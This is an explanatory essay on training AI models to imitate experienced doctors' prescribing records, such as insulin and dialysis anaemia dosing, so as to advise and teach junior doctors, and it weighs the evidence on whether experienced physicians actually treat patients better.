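# Training AI on Experienced Doctors' Treatment Records to Guide and Teach Junior Doctors

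## The proposal and the steps of its argument

Hospitals keep records of what their doctors prescribe, and a computer model trained on those records can predict what an experienced doctor would prescribe for a new patient. Several research groups have proposed showing these predictions as treatment advice to junior doctors and to clinics without a specialist. They hope to pass on judgement that specialists gained in practice and that textbooks do not contain.

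For example, a doctor in the first years of practice may have to decide how many units of insulin to give a ward patient with type 2 diabetes before dinner. Too little leaves the patient's blood sugar high, too much can push it dangerously low, and the guideline leaves room for judgement in between. A screen shows the last three days of glucose readings and injections, along with the dose that a model predicts an experienced endocrinologist (a specialist in diabetes and hormones) would order. The junior doctor can accept that dose or change it.

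Similar software exists. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model fitted to 38,406 insulin doses from the records of 3,275 patients. The model's typical error on test data was about 1.3 units. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the same research group showed advice from a newer dosing model to clinicians with one to three years of experience.

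### What an imitation model estimates

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every state a patient can be in. Doctors follow policies whether or not they could write them down. A demonstrator is a clinician whose recorded decisions serve as training examples. An imitation model is trained to predict which treatment clinicians chose for patients in a given state. Machine-learning researchers call this method behaviour cloning, or imitation learning.

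The "state" can be large. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, modelled the care of children supported by a machine that does some of the work of the heart or lungs. Each hour's state is a list of 48 values, including heart rate, blood gases and ventilator settings. The policy maps that list to four decisions, each to raise, lower or leave unchanged a quantity such as oxygen concentration.

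Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives a compact notation. X stands for the recorded features of the patient, T for the treatment, and π₀ for the policy that the demonstrators actually followed. The imitation model is an estimate of that policy, π̂(T|X), the probability of treatment T given features X. Training looks for the policy closest to the demonstrators' own:

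π̂ = arg min over π of KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which adjusts the model to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. Suppose specialists saw a hundred patients with identical recorded features, and raised the dose for 70, left it unchanged for 25 and lowered it for 5. A model that fits these cases perfectly gives the three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, regardless of what happened to the patients afterwards. Software that displays the most likely option will therefore advise raising the dose.

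*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the behaviour policy, the pattern of treatment in current practice, from a target policy, an alternative strategy for choosing treatment. An imitation model estimates the behaviour policy of the doctors whose records it is trained on. The proposal is bold because it would give junior doctors that estimate as their target policy.

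### How it differs from other advice systems

An outcome-trained model is trained to predict or improve what happens to the patient, whatever the clinician chose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one for insulin dosing in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. One component predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and another searches for doses that keep glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. They objected that learning from expert decisions alone assumes the experts perform optimally. But they also trained the system on clinicians' doses, to keep its advice within a reasonable range, so it is a hybrid. Good results from a hybrid are only partly evidence about imitating clinicians, which matters because much of the work on insulin comes from this group.

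In a hand-written guideline system, experts state the rules and programmers encode them. *Physician Compliance With a Computerized Clinical Decision Support System for Anemia Management* describes one that a dialysis centre adopted in 2019. Kidney specialists wrote its rules, which recommend doses of iron and of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, based on a patient's haemoglobin levels and recent prescriptions. For the same task, Ohara, Ikeda and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence supported anemia control system (AISACS) to prevent anemia*, trained a model to imitate the dosing decisions of experienced physicians. Imitation is attractive because it might also capture knowledge that experts cannot put into words, which hand-written rules leave out.

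A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is trained first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that users prefer. In Weisenthal's notation, it estimates the probability of an answer A given a question Q. Its answers about statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) would focus on side effects if its training text about them were mostly online discussion of side effects, and on how the drugs work if that text were mostly physiology textbooks. This argument concerns what the model is trained to do, and the advice may still be good. Weisenthal grants that a chatbot that looks up the guideline might do as well as a doctor.

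A language model trained on medical notes, with the findings as input and the treatment plan as output, is an imitation model that takes prose instead of a table of numbers. *Clinical large language model centered on electronic medical records* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AI4Doctor, which goes some way in this direction. Its developers combined data from patient records with the insights of practising physicians, hoping to transfer the knowledge of "seasoned doctors". Weisenthal is wary of copying notes, because fluent medical vocabulary can make a copied plan look reasoned.

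### Copying clinicians and solving the treatment problem

Weisenthal's main argument is that predicting what clinicians do and finding the best treatment are different mathematical problems. He calls the latter the treatment problem and writes its solution as

π* = arg max over π of E[U(T, X)]

where U is the patient's utility, a measure of how good the result is for that patient, and E is its average over patients if doctors followed policy π. For a statin, X holds age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and so on, and T is 1 if the doctor prescribes the drug and 0 if not. Utility depends on later strokes and heart attacks, on side effects such as muscle damage, and on how much this particular patient minds each of them.

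The formula for imitation does not include U. Weisenthal imagines a medical community whose clinicians prescribe statins based only on cholesterol levels. A perfect copy of them would do the same, however many of their patients had heart attacks. Likewise, if a community does not know how to treat a disease, copying its doctors reproduces that ignorance.

He does not dismiss imitation, though. It can carry evidence at second hand when the demonstrators themselves followed the evidence, and departing from standard practice has dangers of its own. One can therefore combine the two aims and maximise

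E[U(T, X)] − λ · d(π, π̂)

where d measures the distance from ordinary practice and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. Doctors make this trade-off informally all the time. If most colleagues would prescribe a statin but the patient wants to avoid side effects at any cost, the doctor who advises against the drug has in effect set λ to zero.

Imitation alone therefore cannot solve the treatment problem, but the proposal doesn't require it to. It requires only that patients do better, on average, when a junior doctor decides with the advice than when the same junior decides without it. A copy of a good but imperfect specialist could meet that requirement. Weisenthal's argument does establish that the benefit has to come from the demonstrators' own medical skill, because training adds no medical quality that they lacked, apart from smoothing out their inconsistencies.

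A specialist's experience should be most useful to a junior doctor where trial evidence is lacking, but that is also where it is hardest to check. Weisenthal notes that good trial data on statins may be lacking for young, otherwise healthy patients with high cholesterol, so doctors rely on the patients they have seen. That experience can mislead them. If patients who go without statins tend to be sicker to begin with, a doctor may credit the drug with a difference it did not make, and the model will copy the resulting habit.

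### Who makes the proposal, and why

The usual motive is a shortage of specialists. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, point out that endocrinologists remain scarce while diabetes becomes more common, and that guidelines cannot fully allow for differences between patients. Fujihara, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Approach to Decision Making for Insulin Initiation in Japanese Patients*, trained models on the decisions of Japanese diabetes specialists to help general physicians judge when to start insulin. *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* describes a model trained on endocrinologists' past prescriptions that is also meant for general physicians.

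Other papers make the case in terms of scale. *ClinicNet* describes software that predicts the drugs, procedures and consultations a hospital clinician will order, much as a shopping site predicts purchases. The paper's premise is that expertise is so hard to maintain and reproduce that nobody can deliver it consistently to every patient. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* (Ip, Prahalad and colleagues, 2022) starts from the millions of people with limited access to specialist care, and notes that existing ways of guiding family doctors take up specialists' time.

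The need is greatest in poorer countries. In *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children*, Nkhono, van Lieshout and colleagues (2026) cite proposals to bring expert knowledge to local staff through smartphone applications, and to let non-specialists take over tasks normally reserved for specialists. Practice is well behind these proposals. In 18 of the 26 studies they reviewed, researchers built models to predict how ill a child would become or whether the child would die, and very few of the studies dealt with the choice of treatment.

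A shortage of specialists also leaves junior doctors with less supervision. Juniors learn to set doses partly from a senior colleague's corrections, which they don't get on a ward with no specialist. But most of these groups offer help at the moment of decision. The claim that juniors will also learn from this help is separate and more ambitious.

### The six premises

Laid out in full, the argument for the proposal runs as follows.

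1. Experienced clinicians make some treatment decisions better than textbooks alone allow. The skill in question is experiential judgement: skill in choosing treatment that comes from practice and that guidelines and textbooks leave out. Fujihara and colleagues offer the first insulin prescription as an example, since no absolute standard exists for when to start and the doctor has to rely on knowledge of the disease and long experience. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* calls such skill tacit knowledge and cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell".

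2. Their records hold enough to recover that skill. A specialist may respond to a patient's colour, to a remark from a relative, or to a suspicion that the tablets stay in the packet. If none of this reaches the record, X does not contain it. The models of Fujihara and colleagues worked from seven items: age, sex, body mass index, years with diabetes, long-term blood sugar, blood pressure status and kidney function.

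3. A model keeps the skill and sheds enough of the error. Some error is noise, variation in a clinician's decisions that the patient's condition does not explain and that averages out over many cases. Systematic error recurs in the same direction for the same kind of patient, and averaging leaves it in place. The premise is that what remains after training is still clearly better than what the junior would do alone.

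4. The skill still holds where the junior works. A policy from a large teaching hospital may presuppose drugs, tests and follow-up visits that a district clinic cannot offer. Patients differ too, and so do local customs, a problem familiar from IBM's Watson for Oncology, which specialists at one New York cancer centre trained and hospitals in Asia then used.

5. Juniors decide better with the advice. This concerns aided performance, how well a clinician decides while the model's advice is on view. It depends on the junior as much as on the model. Good advice does nothing for the patient if the junior ignores it, and bad advice does harm if the junior trusts it.

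6. They keep the gain without it. This concerns retained learning, how much better a clinician decides after the model has gone.

Decision support needs the first five premises, and training also needs the sixth. The junior from the insulin ward might move after six months to a hospital without the software. If the junior's doses there are no better than they would have been without those six months of advice, the system supported the junior's decisions but taught nothing. Patients on the first ward may still have benefited, so a failure of premise 6 would not undermine the case for decision support.

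The argument depends on all its premises, so moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in the whole. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent, and the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and no single set could cover all of medicine, because the argument may hold for insulin on a hospital ward but fail for cancer drugs in a rural clinic.

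A good enough trial could show whether decision support works for a particular drug in a particular hospital, even if premises 1 to 4 had not been established. Researchers would randomly assign junior doctors to work with or without the advice, then compare how their patients fared. If the advised doctors' patients fared better, premises 1 to 4 would help to explain why.

A study's result therefore depends on how it defines a better decision. He and colleagues scored each clinician's dose by its distance from the dose that a panel of three endocrinology specialists recommended. A junior doctor's score improves as their doses get closer to the specialists', whether or not the specialists are right, so the score assumes premise 1. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a similar measure, but the two endocrinologists who set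 the reference doses could see the doses that patients had received and the glucose levels that followed. This hindsight makes the reference doses more trustworthy, though they are still expert opinions about what would have been best.

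## Whether experienced doctors treat patients better

When researchers have compared doctors by age or years in practice, they have often found that the older ones do worse, at least outside surgery. Most patients and doctors probably accept the first premise, that experience improves some treatment decisions. The comparisons are weaker evidence against it than they first appear, because they mostly measure something other than the judgement that an imitation model is supposed to pass on. They are stronger evidence against the idea that a developer can use seniority to pick the right doctors to copy.

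### What experience could add

Polanyi illustrated tacit knowledge with face recognition. People can pick a friend out of a crowd but can't state the rule they used, so they can't teach it in writing. Experiential judgement in medicine would work similarly. A doctor would see that a patient needs a smaller dose but struggle to explain why.

Researchers who study medical training hold that a doctor gradually builds an "illness script" for each disease, a mental outline of who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body, what symptoms and signs it causes, and how it usually unfolds. With a breathless patient, a student reasons from physiology one finding at a time, while an experienced doctor recognises the script for heart failure almost at once and then focuses on whatever does not fit. The theory was first applied to diagnosis, and some researchers now also describe "management scripts"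 for treatment.

Suppose a 70-year-old with type 2 diabetes is in hospital with a flare of lung disease. Steroid tablets have raised the patient's glucose, so the team has increased the insulin. This morning they halved the steroid dose, and the patient left most of lunch. A guideline typically gives a target glucose range, a starting dose based on body weight and a warning to reduce insulin as the steroids come down, but the doctor largely has to judge how much to reduce tonight's dose. An endocrinologist who has treated several hundred such patients may have a good sense of how fast the steroid effect fades and whether someone this ill will eat dinner.

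Illness scripts explain how a doctor can decide quickly in such a case, but the decision can still be wrong. The doctor may have built the script from unusual patients, or from a mistaken idea of what made patients better. Finding out whether experience helps therefore requires looking at how patients fare.

### Years in practice and quality of care

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 59 articles, containing 62 evaluations, that related a doctor's age or years in practice to some measure of knowledge or quality. In 32 evaluations, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen found no association, and two found that performance rose at first and then fell. Only two found that older or more experienced doctors did better, one on every outcome and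 the other on only some.

The pattern was clearest for factual knowledge, where older doctors did worse in all 12 studies. It also appeared in prescribing. In a Canadian study of 3,293 doctors treating stable angina (chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries), the odds of prescribing aspirin were 42 per cent lower for doctors with more than 20 years in practice than for those with fewer than 10, but the doctors did not differ in their use of two other kinds of heart drug. Only seven studies measured patient outcomes, and in four of them younger doctors' patients did better on at least one outcome. In the strongest study, which covered 39,007 patients admitted with heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for every year since the treating doctor had left medical school.

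This finding counts against equating experience with quality, but the review could hardly have detected judgement gained from experience. Most of its studies scored doctors on examination questions or on whether they followed accepted standards, both of which textbooks cover. Choudhry and colleagues also left out studies of decisions where nobody knows the best practice, because such decisions cannot be marked right or wrong. The proposal is meant to provide an expert's advice on those decisions. The reviewers acknowledged that older doctors might have better judgement in complex cases, and noted that nobody had rigorously assessed this.

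The findings still matter for an imitation model, because its training data do not separate tacit from explicit knowledge. A model trained on an older cardiologist's prescriptions may learn to adjust doses skillfully, but it will also learn to omit aspirin that the cardiologist should have prescribed.

Patient deaths are a better test of doctors than adherence to guidelines, because they reflect judgement as well as knowledge. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) analysed 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over. The 18,854 doctors were hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients and usually work in scheduled shifts. Which hospitalist a patient gets therefore depends mostly on the day of admission, which is fairly close to random assignment. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and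 adjusted for the patients' diagnoses, other illnesses and income.

Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2018) did a similar study of 45,826 surgeons and 892,187 patients in *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients*. They included only emergency and other urgent operations, because patients and surgeons then have less chance to choose each other. They found the opposite result.

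| Doctor's age | Hospitalists: patients who died within 30 days of admission | Surgeons: patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40 to 49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 50 to 59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

The gap among hospitalists is large enough to matter: if age itself caused it, one more patient would survive for every 77 who moved from a doctor over 60 to one under 40. The gap among surgeons is much smaller, and later work makes its direction somewhat uncertain. A meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found that mortality among the oldest surgeons' patients was 1.14 times that among middle-aged surgeons' patients, although results varied widely between studies. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17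 studies with 7.3 million patients and found that older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, though many results were inconsistent or insignificant. Only three of the studies covered medical rather than surgical care, and there the evidence favoured younger doctors. The reviewers judged seven of the 17 studies to have a severe or critical risk of bias.

Even a well-established advantage for older surgeons would be of limited use here, because part of a surgeon's skill is manual, and a model can't teach that by predicting orders. Some of the advantage may come from knowing when to operate and when to wait, but mortality rates don't separate that judgment from manual skill.

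These studies also don't match the proposal well, because even the youngest hospitalists had finished residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school in the United States. A 36-year-old hospitalist is "young" in the table but would be an experienced clinician to the junior doctor on the insulin ward. The study therefore compares two groups of possible demonstrators, and doesn't show whether a doctor in the first year of practice treats patients as well as either group. It would be surprising if supervised training added nothing.

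### Caseload and keeping up to date

Years in practice are a stand-in for at least two things that can affect care in opposite ways: how many patients a doctor has treated and how current the doctor's knowledge is. A 62-year-old doctor has usually treated more patients than a 38-year-old, but may have learned to treat heart failure from textbooks that are now out of date.

Tsugawa and colleagues measured caseload directly, dividing the hospitalists into thirds by the number of patients each admitted in a year. In the third with the fewest patients, under about 90 a year, the odds of death rose by 19 per cent for every ten years of the doctor's age. In the middle third they rose by 6 per cent. Among doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, age made no detectable difference, and this group had the lowest mortality overall. Regular practice seems to maintain doctors' skills or make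 up for what they have forgotten. The researchers caution that doctors may instead have low caseloads because their skills are declining, which may lead them to cut down their work or their hospitals to encourage them to do so.

A doctor's caseload also seems to matter in some specialised care. *The influence of hospital volume and physician volume on early mortality* examines acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that can kill within weeks of diagnosis. It reports that patients of the doctors who treated the most cases had about a tenth of the risk of dying within 30 days, after adjustment for other differences. The uncertainty range is a fiftieth to about two thirds, so the true benefit could be much smaller. A hospital's caseload had no clear association with early death, which suggests that the individual doctor mattered.

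According to Choudhry and colleagues, the most likely explanation of their results is that doctors assemble a "toolkit" during training and may not update it regularly. Older doctors seem slower to adopt newly proven treatments. They also seem to find it harder to give up an old practice, such as extensive surgery for early breast cancer, than to add a new drug.

The mortality gap may also reflect a difference between generations, known as a cohort effect, rather than ageing. American hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older hospitalists began as family doctors or office-based physicians, while the younger ones trained for the job from the start. If so, today's 38-year-olds may do just as well at 62. The distinction hardly matters when choosing whose records to copy, because the older doctors' prescriptions reflect their older training either way.

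However, doctors who see more patients don't always provide better care. In *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan*, Miyawaki, Mafi and colleagues (2025) measured low-value care by counting ten kinds of tests and treatments that do patients little or no good, using the records of 1,019 doctors in solo practice and more than 2.5 million patients. Doctors aged 60 and over provided 2.1 more of these services per 100 patients a year than doctors under 40, which fits the American results. But the busiest doctors, who saw 52 or more patients a day, also provided more low-value care than the least busy.

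Heavy caseloads are associated with better care in American hospitals but worse care in Japanese clinics. Haste and the way clinics earn their money may partly explain the difference, and so may what doctors see after treatment. The two most common low-value services in the Japanese study were expectorants and antibiotics for colds and similar infections. Nearly everyone with a cold recovers within a couple of weeks, so a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to ten thousand such patients will see almost all of them get better without learning whether the drug helped.

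### When experience teaches the right lesson

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed this problem in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was best known for documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without appearing to weigh options. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert can observe predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

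If either condition fails, experience can produce confidence without skill. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

Insulin dosing on a ward meets both conditions fairly well. Glucose responds to insulin within hours, a nurse measures it several times a day, and the same doctor often sets the next dose. Feedback on other drugs is slower but still usable. Blood clotting responds to a change in warfarin dose within days, and haemoglobin in dialysis patients responds to a change in the anaemia drug over several weeks. A specialist who adjusts such doses for years gets feedback thousands of times, and some of what the specialist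 learns from it probably never reaches a guideline. The insulin study by Wang and colleagues tests this more directly by comparing junior with senior doctors.

Choosing a drug to prevent cancer from returning after surgery is very different. Suppose 80 per cent of patients survive five years on one drug and 84 per cent on another, a difference that any oncologist would want to know about. An oncologist treats 100 such patients a year for five years, giving each drug to half of them, and then waits five more years for the last results. On average, 200 of the 250 patients on the first drug will survive, and 210 of the 250 on the second. Even if the two groups were alike to begin with, chance alone would make the worse drug look at least as good about one time in eight. In practice the groups would differ, because the oncologist would have chosen drugs to suit the patients. Some patients would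 also have moved away, and newer drugs would probably have replaced both. A large trial can detect a four-point difference that an oncologist would usually miss over a career of personal observation.

Cancer care also includes decisions with quick feedback. An oncologist who lowers a dose because a patient's white blood cells have dropped will see the next count within a week or two. The leukaemia result concerns deaths in the first month, when doctors manage fast-moving complications. It therefore makes sense to consider experience separately for each type of decision, since the same oncologist may have excellent judgement about side effects but no special insight into which drug prolongs life.

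Doctors can also get prompt feedback on the wrong outcome. They used to give the drug lidocaine after a heart attack to prevent dangerous heart rhythms. They could see fewer irregular beats on the monitor, but trials showed that routine use did not help patients survive. In one of the surveys that Choudhry and colleagues considered strongest, doctors under 40 were less likely than older ones to believe in this and other disproved treatments. The older doctors had presumably seen lidocaine reduce irregular beats. Feedback on insulin has a milder version of the same weakness. A specialist can learn from daily readings how to reach a glucose target, but not whether a stricter target would prevent kidney damage ten years later.

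### Copying the masters of traditional Chinese medicine

Traditional Chinese medicine is the hardest case for the premise that experienced doctors treat patients better, because respect for experience is built into the practice. Practitioners examine the tongue and pulse, ask about symptoms, and prescribe a mixture of herbs adjusted to the patient. *Knowledge-guided adaptive educational support for traditional Chinese medicine using large language models* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how students learned this as apprentices to a master before universities took over most of the training. Renowned veteran practitioners have a standing that few Western doctors have, and programmers have tried to capture their knowledge since the 1970s, when a computer program reproduced Guan Youbo's hepatitis treatments.

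Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Research and Development Thinking on the Status of Artificial Intelligence*, give reasons for this work that closely match the proposal's. They hope to use software to pass on famous practitioners' experience, shorten young doctors' training and improve treatment at community clinics. Zhou, Shen and Hou (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into the modernization of traditional Chinese medicine industry*, point out that the best-known practitioners have too little time to see all the patients who want them. They describe FordNet, a system whose developers used more than 20,000 patient records from one such practitioner, Li Jiren.

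Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer- and Generative Adversarial Network–Based Inpatient Traditional Chinese Medicine Prescription Recommendation*, trained a model on 21,295 inpatient records from Guang'anmen Hospital in Beijing. Their stated goal was to match the prescription an expert would write. The model chooses from 819 categories of medicine, and they scored its choices against what the treating physician had prescribed. About 81 per cent of the medicines it recommended were in the physician's prescription, and it found about 68 per cent of the medicines the physician had used.

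These measure concordance, the share of a model's advice that matches what clinicians decided, and they don't show whether the herbs worked.

The evidence has to come from patients' results, which some developers do examine. *Overview of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Chinese Medicine Therapy* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports an analysis of past cases of chronic gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, treated by the groups of two famous practitioners, Yao Naili and Zhang Runshun. The analysis produced four recommended treatment schemes. But symptoms of chronic gastritis come and go. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many will feel better a month later whatever they take, and those who don't improve may go to another doctor. Without a comparison group, we can't separate these effects from the effect of the herbs. Experienced practitioners have the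 same difficulty learning from their own cases. If they change several herbs at once, in a patient who might have improved anyway, they learn very little about any of them.

The prescriptions may still work. Zhou and colleagues note that the herb combinations such systems find often lack a full pharmacological explanation, but a treatment can work before anyone knows why. Li and colleagues cite the malaria drug artemisinin, which the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou extracted from a plant used in traditional medicine and which has saved millions of lives. Doctors trust artemisinin because researchers isolated it and tested it on patients, so its success is a good reason to take traditional remedies seriously but a weaker reason to follow a master's prescriptions faithfully.

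A master's judgement can be tested in a similar way. The master would write a prescription for every patient in a trial, and a pharmacist would then dispense one of three treatments at random: the tailored mixture, a standard formula for the condition or a placebo. If patients on the tailored mixture did better than those on the standard formula, the master's judgement would be improving treatment, and it would be worth copying.

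Newer educational software can be tested without measuring whether experienced doctors treat patients better. Hu and colleagues built a tutoring system around the *Golden Mirror of Medicine*, a Qing dynasty medical compendium, and randomly assigned 125 student volunteers to use it, use a general language model or study on their own. The tutor group scored highest on a test given immediately afterwards. The test measured how well students had learned the material, which doesn't show whether the remedies in it work.

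### Whom to copy

Seniority is a fair guide to skill in decisions that a specialist makes often, provided the same doctor sees the result within days or weeks and the result is close to what matters for the patient. Insulin dosing on a ward meets these conditions. Dosing anaemia drugs in dialysis, where Ohara and colleagues copied experienced physicians, also meets them, though the feedback is slower. Adjusting a heart-lung machine hour by hour in intensive care probably does too. In these cases it is plausible that experienced doctors treat patients better, although the mortality studies do not establish it.

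Experience is a poor guide where results take years to appear, where patients mostly recover anyway, or where good trials have recently shown that a different treatment is better. When choosing a cancer drug or deciding whether to start a statin, a junior doctor should generally trust the trials over a senior colleague's habits. Where trials are lacking, the senior colleague may still be the best adviser available, but in these areas long experience is only weak evidence of that.

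Developers would find it hard to choose doctors by how well their patients do instead of by seniority. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of American licensing examinations, attributes only 5 per cent of the variation in patients' risk of dying to differences between physicians, compared with 12 per cent to differences between hospitals. A doctor's good record over a few hundred patients may therefore be mostly due to luck or a good hospital. Recent caseload is easier to measure, and for hospital care it is better supported by evidence than age is. A developer choosing endocrinologists for an insulin model would do better to find out how many ward patients each treated last year than how long ago each qualified.

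## How a model is trained on treatment records, and what the records leave out

Training a model on good doctors' records achieves little if the records don't contain enough information to recover the doctors' skill. Whether they do is the question behind premise 2, and the answer depends on details of the training that a headline accuracy figure doesn't show. AISACS, which Ohara and colleagues built to copy experienced dialysis physicians, is a useful example because its developers explain nearly every step. Okayama University (2021), where Ohara works, reported Ohara's view that AISACS could "share the knowledge and experiences related to medications".

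Damaged kidneys produce too little of the hormone that stimulates the body to make red blood cells, so anaemia is common among dialysis patients. Doctors treat it with iron and with drugs called erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), which have the same effect as the hormone. Japanese guidelines recommend keeping haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, between 10 and 12 grams per decilitre. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* cites research linking high ESA doses to strokes, blood clots and deaths.

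### Demonstrators, states and actions

The training records came from Shigei Medical Research Hospital and covered January 2015 to May 2019. They contained the treatment decisions of four senior members of the Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy, who managed their patients as a team. AISACS therefore copies the team's shared approach and can't show what any one of the four would have done alone.

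Ohara and colleagues left out patients with inflammation, infection or cancer, and patients who responded poorly to ESAs. This made the remaining decisions easier to learn, but the excluded patients are probably the ones a junior doctor would most want a specialist's help with. They chose periods with many dose changes from the other patients' records, because stable patients' records mostly show unchanged doses. This left 6,080 dosing decisions for 130 patients.

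The developers then defined the patient's state using four blood measurements (haemoglobin, the average size of the red cells, and two indicators of how much iron the body has available), the recent trend in these measurements, and the patient's past doses. They chose these items based on what the physicians reported using. This is sensible, but it may limit the hoped-for capture of tacit knowledge, because the list may miss anything specialists respond to but can't put into words.

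For ESAs, the action at each decision was UP, STAY or DOWN, which suited the hospital's practice of giving the drugs in whole ampoules or syringes. *投薬量管理支援システム* (2024), a Japan Science and Technology Agency sheet offering the patent for licence, attributes the system's high accuracy partly to using these three directions instead of numerical doses. Coarse actions do make agreement easier, since advice of UP matches a physician's decision to raise the dose by any amount. For iron, the only actions were UP and STAY, because hospital rules stopped iron after six weeks.

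Each decision also had to be matched with the data it was based on. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin is 9.6 on 1 March, but the physician gets the result late and raises the dose on 8 March. The raw record pairs the low result with STAY, and pairs the increase with whatever the next blood test shows. A model trained on enough such pairs would learn to ignore low haemoglobin. Ohara and colleagues found that these delays interfered considerably with training, so they moved each UP or DOWN back to the date of the blood test that prompted it. Software made the changes and three physicians confirmed them.

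The developers had to redate the records, but this required judging why each delay occurred. A week's delay may be due to a slow laboratory or a busy clinic, or to a physician who saw a low reading and deliberately waited for another before acting. If the developers mistook that caution for a laboratory or clinic delay, they removed some of the experience they wanted to copy.

### Fitting the model and setting the threshold

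AISACS uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to turn each patient's state into probabilities for UP, STAY and DOWN. Ordinary maximum likelihood works badly here because 5,151 of the 6,080 training decisions were STAY, while 585 were DOWN and 344 were UP. An early version of the network almost always answered STAY, since that answer was usually right.

The standard remedy is to give rare actions more weight. In the usual form of the method, training looks for

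π̂ = arg max over π of Σ w(tᵢ) · log π(tᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the patient's state at decision i, tᵢ is the direction the physicians gave, and w is the weight for that direction. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary maximum likelihood. Developers often set the weights in inverse proportion to how common each action is, which would make each UP count about 15 times as much as a STAY. Even that was not enough for AISACS. Ohara and colleagues strengthened the rare directions further by trial and error, until the model matched the physicians about equally often in all three.

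They then set a decision threshold. AISACS advises STAY only if the probability of STAY is above 0.475, and otherwise advises UP or DOWN, whichever is more probable. They chose 0.475 because, in the training data, it gave a good balance between recognising decisions to change the dose and recognising decisions to keep it the same. A hospital that wanted more frequent changes could raise the threshold.

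The weights and the threshold deliberately make AISACS recommend dose changes more often than the physicians made them. Suppose that for patients with a certain set of results, the physicians raised the dose in 10 cases out of 100 and left it unchanged in 90. With a weight of 15, the 10 increases count as 150 against 90. A perfectly fitted model would give UP a probability of 0.625 and STAY a probability of 0.375, which is below the threshold. The software would therefore recommend an increase, although the physicians chose one in only 10% of these cases. This can be defended, because missing a necessary change may be worse than suggesting an unnecessary one that a doctor can decline. But junior doctors will misunderstand the advice if they take it as what the specialists would do.

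### Why agreement with doctors is a poor measure

Ohara and colleagues tested AISACS in three ways. They left out one training patient at a time, trained the network on the rest, and compared its advice for that patient with the physicians' decisions. They also tested the finished model on the records of 81 patients from the same hospital and 16 patients from a smaller one, Kobayashi Medical Clinic, where four other physicians made the decisions. The results for ESAs were as follows.

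| Test | Decisions | Same direction at the same session | Same change, up to three sessions early | Other advice that reviewers accepted | Total "clinically appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients, left out one at a time | 6,080 | 80% | 9% | 8% | 97% |
| Test records from the same hospital | 1,857 | 77% | 7% | 8% | 92% |
| Records from the smaller hospital | 298 | 72% | 8% | 15% | 95% |

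Concordance of 80 per cent is unimpressive compared with that of a program that always answers STAY. Such a program would have matched the physicians' choice in 5,151 of the 6,080 training decisions, or 84.7 per cent, without ever adjusting a dose.

AISACS did learn something beyond what the trivial program does, which is always to answer STAY. Balanced accuracy, which averages the rate of agreement across the three directions, is a better measure when one action dominates. The trivial program scores 33 per cent, because it is right about every STAY but no UP or DOWN. AISACS would score about 80 per cent on the training patients, since its developers had tuned it to do about equally well in each direction.

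However, if AISACS matched the physicians 80 per cent of the time both when they changed the dose and when they left it alone, the same figures imply that more than half of the changes it advised were ones the physicians did not make at that session. It would have advised about 740 of their 929 dose changes, and about 1,030 changes when they left the dose alone.

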